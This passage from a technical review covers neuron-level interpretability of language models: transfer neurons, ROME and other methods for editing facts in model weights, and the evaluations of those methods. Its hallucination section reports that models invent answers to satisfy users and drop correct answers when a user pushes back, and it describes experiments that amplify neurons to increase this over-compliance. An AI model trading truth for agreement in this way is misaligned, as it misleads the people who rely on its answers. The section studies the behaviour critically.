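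The best evidence for CRANE comes from a version of the same model that was trained further as a chatbot. Le and Li silenced the same neurons they had found in the original model. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. The effect was also selective on open-ended questions, where ratings fell by 2.07 points in Vietnamese and only 0.07 in English, although they fell by 1.31 in Chinese. This suggests that these neurons kept their role after the additional training. The English neurons were less selective, since silencing them lowered ratings more in Vietnamese and Chinese than in English.

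### Transfer neurons

Language-specific neurons seem to mostly control the language of the output. To explain how, Tezuka and Inoue start from the idea that models translate, in a loose sense, between each language and a shared internal representation. On this view, the early layers move text in any language into a shared region of the space of running states, the middle layers process its meaning there, and the last layers move the result to the region for the output language.

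To look for such regions, they ran LLaMA3-8B on the same 1,000 questions in each of five languages and compared the running states at the last token. The languages formed separate clusters in the early layers. The clusters moved together in the middle layers and apart again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

They proposed that certain MLP neurons, which they call transfer neurons, move the running state between these regions. To measure how far a neuron pushes the state towards a cluster, they took the average over many sentences of

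similarity(s + av, c) − similarity(s, c)

where s is the running state just before the MLP block, a and v are the neuron's activation and output vector, and c is the centre of the target cluster. For inbound neurons, which they looked for in layers 1 to 20, the target was the shared region. For outbound neurons, in layers 21 to 32, it was the cluster for a particular language.

The outbound neurons resemble the ones the entropy method finds. Many are in the final layers, and the activations of the top 100 predict moderately well whether a text is in their language. The inbound neurons are mostly much less specific, and different languages share many of them. For Dutch and Italian, the overlap between the two sets of 1,000 inbound neurons was 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. The outbound neurons plausibly make the model write in a particular language after other layers have determined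 the content, which fits Tang and colleagues' results.

Tezuka and Inoue tested whether the inbound neurons matter for answering questions by silencing the top 1,000 for each language, about 0.2% of all neurons. They used questions the model had answered fairly well before the silencing and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
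|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change with inbound neurons silenced | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.41 | -0.49 |
| Change with random neurons silenced | -0.01 | -0.01 | -0.03 | -0.04 |

The neurons pass a test of necessity, at least for Dutch and Italian. But the pattern across languages is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Japanese and Korean start far from the shared region, so they should depend most on neurons that bring them there. Dutch and Italian start close to it, which Tezuka and Inoue used to explain why silencing the neurons affected the running states less in these two languages. Yet silencing harmed answers far more in Dutch and Italian than in Japanese and Korean.

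One possible explanation is that the inbound neurons for Dutch and Italian include many that the model needs for any language close to English, or for answering questions at all. Silencing the same neurons and asking the questions in English would be a simple test. English text needs no transfer in this account, so a large drop in performance would mean that the neurons do something more general.

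The transfer hypothesis also implies that some knowledge neurons should serve the same fact in every language, because the model works out its answers in a shared region. Tezuka and Inoue cite three studies that found such language-agnostic knowledge neurons. One of these, by Chen and colleagues, looked for neurons common to English and Chinese prompts. But it found most of them in the last one or two layers, where, according to the hypothesis, the model should be returning to separate languages.

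The two results could both be correct, because the studies used different models and attribution scores may favour neurons near the output. The shared neurons that Chen and colleagues found might help produce an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. If so, finding the same neurons with prompts in two languages would be good evidence that they are stable across languages, but weak evidence that they store the fact.

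## Editing facts in the weights: what changes and what does not follow

Silencing a fact's neurons shows at most that the model depends on them to recall the fact. Replacing the fact is a harder test of whether researchers know where it is stored and how the model retrieves it. If they do, they should be able to write in a new answer, and the model should then answer related questions consistently with it. Such edits would also be useful for updating outdated facts without expensive retraining.

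There are two ways to write a new answer into an MLP block. Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors of about four neurons. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the matrix W₂ of one layer as a whole. ROME treats the full list of activations in a layer as the key and the layer's full output as the value, whereas Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate entry in a memory.

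### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its running state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
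3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put one recorded state back, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state in layer 15 (of 48), at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The researchers had not expected this effect in the middle layers. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because they are close to the output.

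They then restored the outputs of only the MLP blocks or only the attention blocks. Restoring one block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. Causal tracing therefore identifies a range of layers, not a particular layer or neuron.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt. For "Mitsubishi Electric", however, the important token was "Mitsubishi". Niu and colleagues also found that many facts, as well as grammatical agreement, did not show these two distinct sites.

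### Deriving the ROME update

Meng and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their matrix W is W₂ with rows and columns swapped. If k is the column of activations, the layer outputs Wk. They assume that training has made W the best compromise for a large collection of keys and values. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

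WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edit should add a new pair, k\* and v\*, and disturb the old pairs as little as possible. The new matrix Ŵ must therefore minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. A constraint of this kind adds one term to the equation, with an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then

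Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. It changes the output vector of neuron i by Λ times the i-th coordinate of C⁻¹k\*. ROME therefore changes the output vectors of nearly all the layer's neurons, all along the same line.

The formula has three ingredients.

- *The key k\** represents the subject. It is the average list of activations at the last token of the subject's name, taken over texts that begin with different random words.
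- *The covariance C* records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it once from Wikipedia.
- *The value v\** represents the new answer. They searched for a layer output that makes the model give this answer, and added a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that it still knows what kind of thing the subject is.

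The search for v\* continues until the model gives the new answer, so we should expect the edit to work on the edited prompt. Its success there is weak evidence about where the model stored the old answer.

### How an edit leaks

The formula also predicts what happens to other inputs. For any key k, the layer's output changes by the intended change, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

share(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

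Suppose the layer has two neurons, C is the identity matrix, and the edited key is (1, 0). The share is then the first coordinate of k. The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so it receives none of the change. The key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the edited key and receives 0.6 of the change, even though the edit was not meant to change that input.

The covariance term reduces the leak for common keys. Suppose the text sample also contains nine copies of the key (0.6, 0.8). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.676, -0.432), and the shares change as follows.

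| Key | Share with identity covariance | Share after adding nine copies of (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | -0.64 |

The edit now barely changes the output for the common key, but it causes a large change in the opposite direction for the rare key (0, 1). The formula moves the damage to inputs that are rare in the sample and can't remove it altogether.

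Questions about the same subject are a bigger problem. GPT models process text from left to right, so the key for "The Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence continues "is in downtown" or "was built in". Both sentences therefore receive the full change, and only the choice of v\* can keep the second answer correct.

### Reliability, generality and locality

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). They used falsehoods because a model initially gives them a low probability, so an edit can't succeed just because the new answer was already likely. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. In the first two columns, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the true one. In the last column, it succeeds if the true answer stays more likely for similar subjects,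 such as other physicists.

| | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning inserted the new answer but also spread it to similar subjects, while ROME mostly confined it to the edited subject. After the edit about Curie, the model described his collaboration with "a fellow physician" and still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. It also wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that an edited model generates further "facts" that fit the new one and are probably false.

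*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods and found similar results. It counted an edit as reliable only if the new answer became the model's top prediction. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.2% and 99.8% for reliability on two datasets, 94.9% and 86.6% for generality, and 99.2% and 93.6% for locality.

The reliability of knowledge-neuron edits ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. In Dai and colleagues' own test on BERT, it was 34.4%. Their locality was as high as 90%, but edits that seldom change anything can easily score high on locality.

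ROME does not work on every model. On OPT-13B, its reliability was only 22% in one test and 37% in another. Yao and colleagues traced this to a matrix that ROME's formula must invert but that has no inverse. ROME's locality was also worse on harder questions. After an edit, GPT-J gave the same answer as before to 78.9% of questions about other properties of the edited subject. The figure was 50.4% when the edited statement was placed in front of a question about something else, because the model tended to repeat the new answer.

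### Portability, symmetry and synonyms

Rewordings usually keep the subject's name and change a few words around it, so high generality can still be superficial. Yao and colleagues therefore added a test they called portability, which measures whether the model applies the new fact to related questions. It has three parts:

- another name for the same subject
- the reversed relation, where the question starts from the new answer
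- one further step of reasoning

For the last part, suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. When asked which city he lived in as a student, the model should then answer Ann Arbor rather than Dublin. The researchers used only questions for which the model already knew the second step, here the university's location.

The table gives the results for GPT-J. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with some examples.

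| Method | Another name | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
| IKE | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

On the reasoning questions, the model did little better with the fact in the prompt than after a weight edit, so most of these failures probably reflect GPT-J's weak reasoning. Weak reasoning can't explain the other two columns, where the model applied the fact about 90% of the time when it was in the prompt but less than half the time after a weight edit. The result for other names follows from the ROME formula, because a different name has different tokens and therefore a different key, which may receive only a small share of the change.

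Niu and colleagues proposed two similar tests. The symmetry test checks whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also gives Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The synonymy test checks whether a model edited to give linguistics as someone's field also describes that person as a linguist. The table shows the share of ROME edits that passed each test.

| Model | Edited relation | Reliability | Test | Passed |
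|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | capital of | 96.4% | symmetry | 23.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | capital | 99.8% | symmetry | 25.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | field of work | 99.8% | synonymy | 52.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | capital of | 100% | symmetry | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | capital | 100% | symmetry | 33.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | field of work | 100% | synonymy | 58.4% |

One edit made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit changed the recommended professional for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

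The symmetry test is harsher than it looks, because Rome is the capital of Italy and the edit doesn't deny it, so "Italy" is a reasonable answer. The sentence about Ottawa would be a fairer test, because the edit does imply that Ottawa is no longer the capital. Meng and colleagues had warned that ROME works in only one direction, as did *But is it really in Rome*, an early critique of the method. They argued that the model stores the two directions separately, so changing both requires two edits.

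If that is right, the edit may have changed exactly what it targeted, but it targeted only the model's response to a particular name, which is less than what people mean by a fact. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same limit across languages. Edits made in one language with ROME, MEMIT and other methods often failed to carry over to another. If models answer in a representation that all languages share, as Tezuka and Inoue proposed, these edits mostly don't reach it.

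### Does it matter where the fact was?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, measured the tracing effect at several layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at each of those layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

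Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, even though they should be if edits work best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (-0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer predicted 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing to the prediction.

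The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and all the others. But the high scores show that editing within layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, worked even though tracing placed many facts outside that range.

One reading is that the location of a fact is irrelevant to editing it. A programmer can change what a program prints by assigning a new value to y on any line between the original calculation of y and the print statement, without changing that calculation. ROME may do something similar by adding a signal strong enough to override whatever the rest of the model retrieves. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a model could store a fact equally well in any middle MLP layer. It also fits the arithmetic of the update,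 since ROME adds a matrix to the old weights, and subtracting that matrix would restore them exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the matrix's rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

The other reading is that causal tracing and ROME test different things. Causal tracing shows which activations carry enough information to restore a true answer after noise has hidden the subject. ROME changes weights to produce a false answer, with no noise on the subject. Hase and colleagues tested this reading with four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In the task closest to tracing, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the weights until the model gave the true answer anyway. Tracing results predicted the success of these edits to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

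The second reading therefore explains part of the mismatch, but the first explains more of the evidence. An edit can override an answer at many places in a model, so a successful edit is not evidence that the researcher found where the fact was originally stored.

Hase and colleagues concluded that a better understanding of how models work may not always help us change their behaviour. Niu and colleagues accepted Hase's doubts about tracing but rejected this conclusion. They argued that the problem is that editing methods consider only the MLP blocks, and that an account of the whole computation, including attention, could still be a useful guide.

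### Editing a few neurons again

More recent work has returned to single neurons in the hope of fewer side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure of ROME and MEMIT. After an edit that moves the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, models often answer "Los Angeles" to unrelated questions about the Games. We would expect this error from keys that represent only the subject.

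The FiNE method scores each neuron for each token of the current answer. The score is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, multiplied by how strongly its output vector favours that token. FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons outside the last few layers, because changing those layers can harm the model's language. It then learns a vector to add to each selected neuron's output vector. Training rewards the new answer, penalises other changes to the model's predictions on the prompt, and discourages the model from repeating the answer.

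The table shows results for GPT-J. "Consequences" tests what follows logically from the new fact, and "other questions" is the share of answers about the same subject that did not change. Fluency measures how varied the model's wording is, so a lower number means more repetition.

| Method | Edit works | Another name | Consequences | Other questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5% | 21.7% | 14.8% | – | 612 |
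| Knowledge neurons | 18.1% | 17.9% | 10.8% | 80.2% | 580 |
| ROME | 99.2% | 74.1% | 16.1% | 37.4% | 600 |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | 56.5% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 592 |
| FiNE | 99.8% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 84.2% | 546 |
| IKE (fact in the prompt) | 100.0% | 98.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% | – |

FiNE improves on the earlier neuron edits and preserves other answers about the subject far better than ROME. But it reduced fluency more than the other weight edits did, and it barely improved answers to questions about what follows from the edited fact. The unedited model already gave the expected answer to 14.8% of those questions, and FiNE added less than three percentage points.

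The locality test also favours FiNE. Only 0.9% of its questions are about a different subject from the edited fact, and the rest are about other facts concerning the same subject. Same-subject questions are hard for ROME, because its edit is tied to the subject regardless of the question. FiNE has a different weakness, because it selects neurons that promote the old answer. The neurons that help the model answer "Tokyo" to a question about the Olympics may also help it answer "Tokyo" when someone asks for the capital of Japan. A fair test would include many questions about other subjects that share the old answer.

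FiNE's success also does not show whether the selected neurons held the fact. As with the earlier neuron edits, other neurons active on the prompt might have worked just as well. Dai and colleagues added fixed vectors, while FiNE learns its vectors until the edit works, and that difference alone could account for much of the rise from 18.1% to 99.8%.

### Many edits in a row

The usual evaluation edits one fact, tests the model, and undoes the edit before making the next one, but a maintained model would have to keep all its edits. When Yao and colleagues left the edits in place, ROME worked well for the first 10 but had deteriorated by 100. MEMIT also deteriorated beyond 100 edits, though less sharply. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), a later comparison of ten methods, found that ROME, MEMIT and two other weight-editing methods had success rates close to zero after a series of edits.

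In the two-neuron example, suppose a second edit, with the key (0.6, 0.8), follows the first one at (1, 0). With identity covariance, the output for the first key shifts by 0.6 of the second change, so the first fact no longer has the value the researcher gave it. ROME's covariance term offers little protection, because Meng and colleagues calculated it from ordinary text before any edits.

Small side effects also add up. If each edit changes some unrelated output by 5% of the size of a typical edit, and these changes point in random directions, 100 edits together change that output by about half the size of a typical edit. If the changes all point the same way, the total is five times the size of a typical edit.

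MEMIT avoids part of the problem by calculating many edits together. According to the 2023 survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning*, it can store thousands of new facts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, its reliability and generality stayed high after 1,000 simultaneous edits, but its locality fell.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposes a stricter form of protection called "null-space constrained" editing. It restricts edits to the null space of the protected keys, which contains the directions perpendicular to all of them, so the layer's output for those keys doesn't change.

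In the two-neuron example, the only direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, -0.6). An edit along it can still make the full change at (1, 0) and leave (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but the unprotected key (0, 1) receives -0.75 of the change. If (0, 1) also needed protection, no direction would be left for the edit. A real layer has much more room because it has thousands of dimensions, but ordinary text probably uses most of them a little, in which case the method has to treat rarely used directions as unused.

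This kind of constraint improves locality, but we shouldn't expect it to improve portability. An edit that preserves the outputs for every key except the subject's will also preserve them for the subject's other names and for the reversed sentence, where they should change. The geometry of the keys doesn't indicate which inputs a new fact should affect. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) says that AlphaEdit, like ROME and MEMIT, relies on assumptions about how a model stores facts in its weights.

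Other methods, such as GRACE, leave the original weights alone. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate lookup table. In the comparison of ten methods, GRACE retained more than 90% of its edits after a long series of them. But only WISE showed any portability, and it scored about 10 out of 100. Most of the methods either lost their edits or kept them as isolated answers.

### Tests closer to ordinary use

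Until recently, many evaluations also used teacher forcing, which gives the model help that no user could give. Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. With teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

Suppose the new answer is "University of Michigan" and the edited model still starts its answer with "Trinity". In ordinary use, the edit has failed. With teacher forcing, the researcher supplies "University" and then "University of", and the model may well predict "of" and "Michigan". If the score is the share of correct tokens, the failed edit would then get two out of three.

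When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) switched from teacher forcing to free generation and kept everything else the same, every method's reliability fell, and the weakest methods fell the most. Teacher forcing had therefore also understated some of the differences between methods. Some newer papers have changed how they evaluate edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses free generation as a core measure and adds a test of general abilities.

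Measures of side effects have a related problem. An unedited model has no side effects, so a good measure should give it a perfect score. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that on one of two accuracy measures, an unedited LLaMA-3 8B model scored 35.7% on one half of a standard set of questions and 0% on the other half. A low score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused side effects.

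Free generation still can't show whether the model has understood the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this with negation. After an edit that makes "English" the answer to a question, the model should not answer "English" to the opposite question. The paper tested all four combinations of positive and negative statements in the edit and the test, and the scores differed only slightly. It concluded that the edits mostly create a shortcut from the other words in the prompt to the new answer. Some of this may come from the models' difficulty with negation, which would also affect facts learned in training. Even so, an edit that produces the same answer to opposite questions has not replaced one belief with another. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) similarly criticizes standard evaluations for checking the text of a short answer but not whether the new knowledge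 has displaced the old.

There is still no good evidence that weight edits make a model more accurate outside these benchmarks. CounterFact consists of false statements, so a high score on it shows that a researcher can control one answer, not that the model has become more truthful. Scores fall on tests closer to ordinary use, which involve many edits, related questions and free generation. When a model needs to reason with a new fact, putting the fact in the prompt has worked much better. In Pan and colleagues' test, this got 59.0% of consequences correct, compared with 17.5% for the best weight edit of its kind. *Knowledge Updating?* calls in its full title for an end to model editing in favour of supplying facts in context.

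A convincing demonstration of fact editing would start from a model's real errors instead of invented ones. Researchers would correct a few hundred of them, leave all the edits in place, and compare the edited model's free-form answers with those of the original model given the same corrections in its prompt. The questions would have to cover the corrected facts, their consequences, and a large sample of facts that the original model already got right.

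## Hallucination neurons: a claim and its replication

An engineer has to know the right answer to edit a fact. If certain neurons were active whenever a model made something up, an engineer could use them to flag false answers on any subject without knowing the right ones, and silencing the neurons might make false answers less common. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported such neurons in six models and called them hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. They found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict fairly well whether an answer was false.

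Other researchers have since confirmed that a few neurons can be used to detect false answers. It is much less clear that these particular neurons are special, or that changing them makes a model more truthful.

### From false answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They asked each model each question ten times and kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, leaving out cases where the model declined to answer. This gave them 1,000 examples of each kind. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer, rather than filler such as "The answer is".

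They measured a neuron's contribution at each token as the length of the vector it adds to the running state, divided by the length of the MLP block's whole output:

contribution of neuron i = |aᵢ| ‖vᵢ‖ / ‖FFN(h)‖

For example, if a neuron's activation is 2, its output vector has length 0.3, and the block's output has length 12, the neuron's contribution is 2 × 0.3 / 12 = 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards the right answer can score as highly as one that pushes it towards a wrong answer.

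For every response, the researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the contributions into a probability, to identify the answer tokens of false responses. The counterexamples were the answer tokens of true responses and the other tokens of all responses. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the labels for true and false answers, presumably by mistake.) An L1 penalty pushed most of the weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one of them raised the predicted probability that the answer was false.

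In this design, all ten responses to a question have the same label, so the true and false answers come from different questions. Models presumably make more mistakes about obscure people and places, so a neuron that responds to obscure names could help the classifier without representing anything about truth.

### How well the neurons detect false answers

To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues sampled one new response per question. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set about invented entities, such as a medicine that does not exist. The table shows the percentage of responses classified correctly, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

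| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
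| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 10 points or more. Because the classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, their results on biomedical questions are good evidence that they detect something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where the H-neurons scored 43.1%, worse than both random neurons and guessing. The paper nevertheless says that H-neurons beat random ones across all models and settings. Other models' high scores on this test may also be less impressive than they look. A question about an invented medicine has no true answer, so the correct response is presumably to decline, and telling an answer from a refusal may be easier than telling a true answer from a false one. Even random neurons reached 80.9%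 in Mistral-7B.

### Over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suspected that H-neurons contribute to over-compliance, their term for a model's tendency to satisfy the user's request at the expense of truth or safety. Inventing an answer is one example, because it gives the user what they seem to want. If this is right, the same neurons should also affect behaviour that has little to do with recalling facts.

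They tested this by multiplying the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measuring how often the model:

- accepted a false premise, as in a question about the feathers of cats
- answered from a passage containing made-up information
- abandoned a correct answer after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

A fourth test, on harmful requests, showed the same general trend as these three. Compliance mostly rose with the factor, although it dropped temporarily in some models. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

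These tests support the idea that the neurons affect compliance, but two design choices weaken the evidence. The paper describes no control in which the researchers scaled random neurons by the same factors. In the test with made-up information, the prompt asked the model to answer from the passage, so a model that did so was following a reasonable instruction.

Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an undated post on a personal blog, supplies the missing control for one model, Gemma-3-4B. Nguyen repeated the search and found 38 neurons. Amplifying them raised compliance with the made-up passages by 6.3 percentage points, while scaling random neurons had no clear effect. But 86% of test items gave the same result at every scaling factor. Nguyen also found that some apparent resistance at high factors was a scoring error. The model had stopped answering with a letter, and the scoring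 program counted this as a refusal to follow the passage.

None of Gao and colleagues' four tests measured how often the models gave false answers to ordinary questions. The researchers did measure accuracy on TriviaQA with the neurons silenced, but they used it to set the strength of the L1 penalty, choosing the value that maximized the sum of this accuracy and the classifier's accuracy. This choice favored neurons that could be silenced with little harm on TriviaQA, so a lack of harm there is not independent evidence that the neurons are specific to hallucination.

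### Present before instruction tuning

Companies build a chatbot by pre-training a base model on a large body of text and then training it further to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues argued that H-neurons come from pre-training, even though over-compliance sounds like a product of the later training.

The researchers trained the classifiers on the finished chatbots, then applied them without retraining to the corresponding base models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifiers scored above 0.5 for all six base models on all three datasets, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA.

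The researchers also compared each neuron's input and output weights before and after instruction tuning, and ranked all neurons on a scale from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). The H-neurons in Mistral-Small had an average rank of about 0.97. In the Gemma and Llama models their average was above 0.58, compared with 0.5 for all neurons.

This is good evidence that the signal for detecting false answers exists before instruction tuning. The researchers did not scale the neurons in the base models, so the result does not show whether over-compliance also exists before tuning. Instruction tuning could change how later layers use a neuron's output without changing the neuron's own weights.

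### Why the L1 penalty picks arbitrarily

The list of H-neurons depends on how the regression chooses among neurons that carry the same information. With an L1 penalty, the regression minimises

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

where θᵢ is the weight of neuron i and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that neurons A and B always have the same contribution, and that the best prediction requires a total weight of 2. The regression can give all of it to A, all of it to B, or 1 to each. The predictions are identical and the penalty is 2λ in every case, so nothing in the formula favours one neuron over the other.

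Real neurons are never exact duplicates, so small differences in the data decide the matter. Suppose that A and B differ on only two of ten answers:

| | Answers 1–4 (false) | Answers 5–8 (true) | Answer 9 (false) | Answer 10 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Neuron B | active | inactive | inactive | active |

Each neuron predicts nine answers correctly. Suppose a researcher resamples the data by drawing ten answers at random, with repeats allowed, and draws answer 9 twice and answer 10 not at all. Moving weight from B to A now leaves the penalty unchanged, doesn't affect predictions where the two neurons agree, and improves the prediction for answer 9. The regression therefore gives all the weight to A. If the draw instead contains answer 10 twice and answer 9 not at all, B gets all the weight.

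The two classifiers detect false answers about equally well, but their lists share no neurons. A classifier can detect a behaviour as long as its selected neurons carry enough information about it, but localising the behaviour requires showing that neurons outside the list don't carry the same information. The regression doesn't check this. In the example, silencing A would leave the same information available from B.

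An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of the weights. A weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of 4λ, while a weight of 1 on each of two neurons gives 2λ, so the regression tends to share weight among similar neurons. If the L1 and L2 versions rank different neurons highest, the L1 list was probably a somewhat arbitrary choice from groups of similar neurons. The L1 list also depends on the strength of the penalty. When Nguyen loosened it, the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the classifier.

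### Five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, turned these concerns into five checks for any claim that a behaviour depends on a small set of neurons:

1. *Correlation*: do the selected neurons have close correlates outside the set?
2. *Resampling*: does the search select the same neurons from resampled data?
3. *Choice of penalty*: do L1 and L2 penalties favour the same neurons?
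4. *Control neurons*: does changing the selected neurons do more than changing random neurons in the same layers?
5. *Other data and models*: does the search find the same neurons on another dataset or in another model?

They applied the checks to Gemma-3-4B and its medical version, MedGemma-4B, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Detection worked again. In Gemma, a classifier that used 9 of the model's 348,160 neurons had an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA. A classifier with eight neurons scored 0.974 on BioASQ, and one with four scored 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on all three datasets.

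The selection of neurons did much worse. The table shows the first three checks for Gemma, with the researchers' suggested thresholds. The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Check | Sign of trouble | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to one outside the set | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
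| Overlap between resampled selections | under 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of neurons also ranked highest with L2 | under 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close correlate that the regression left out. The paper does not report how many randomly chosen neurons have one, so this may be normal in this model. Even if it is, it would make the L1 selection unreliable.
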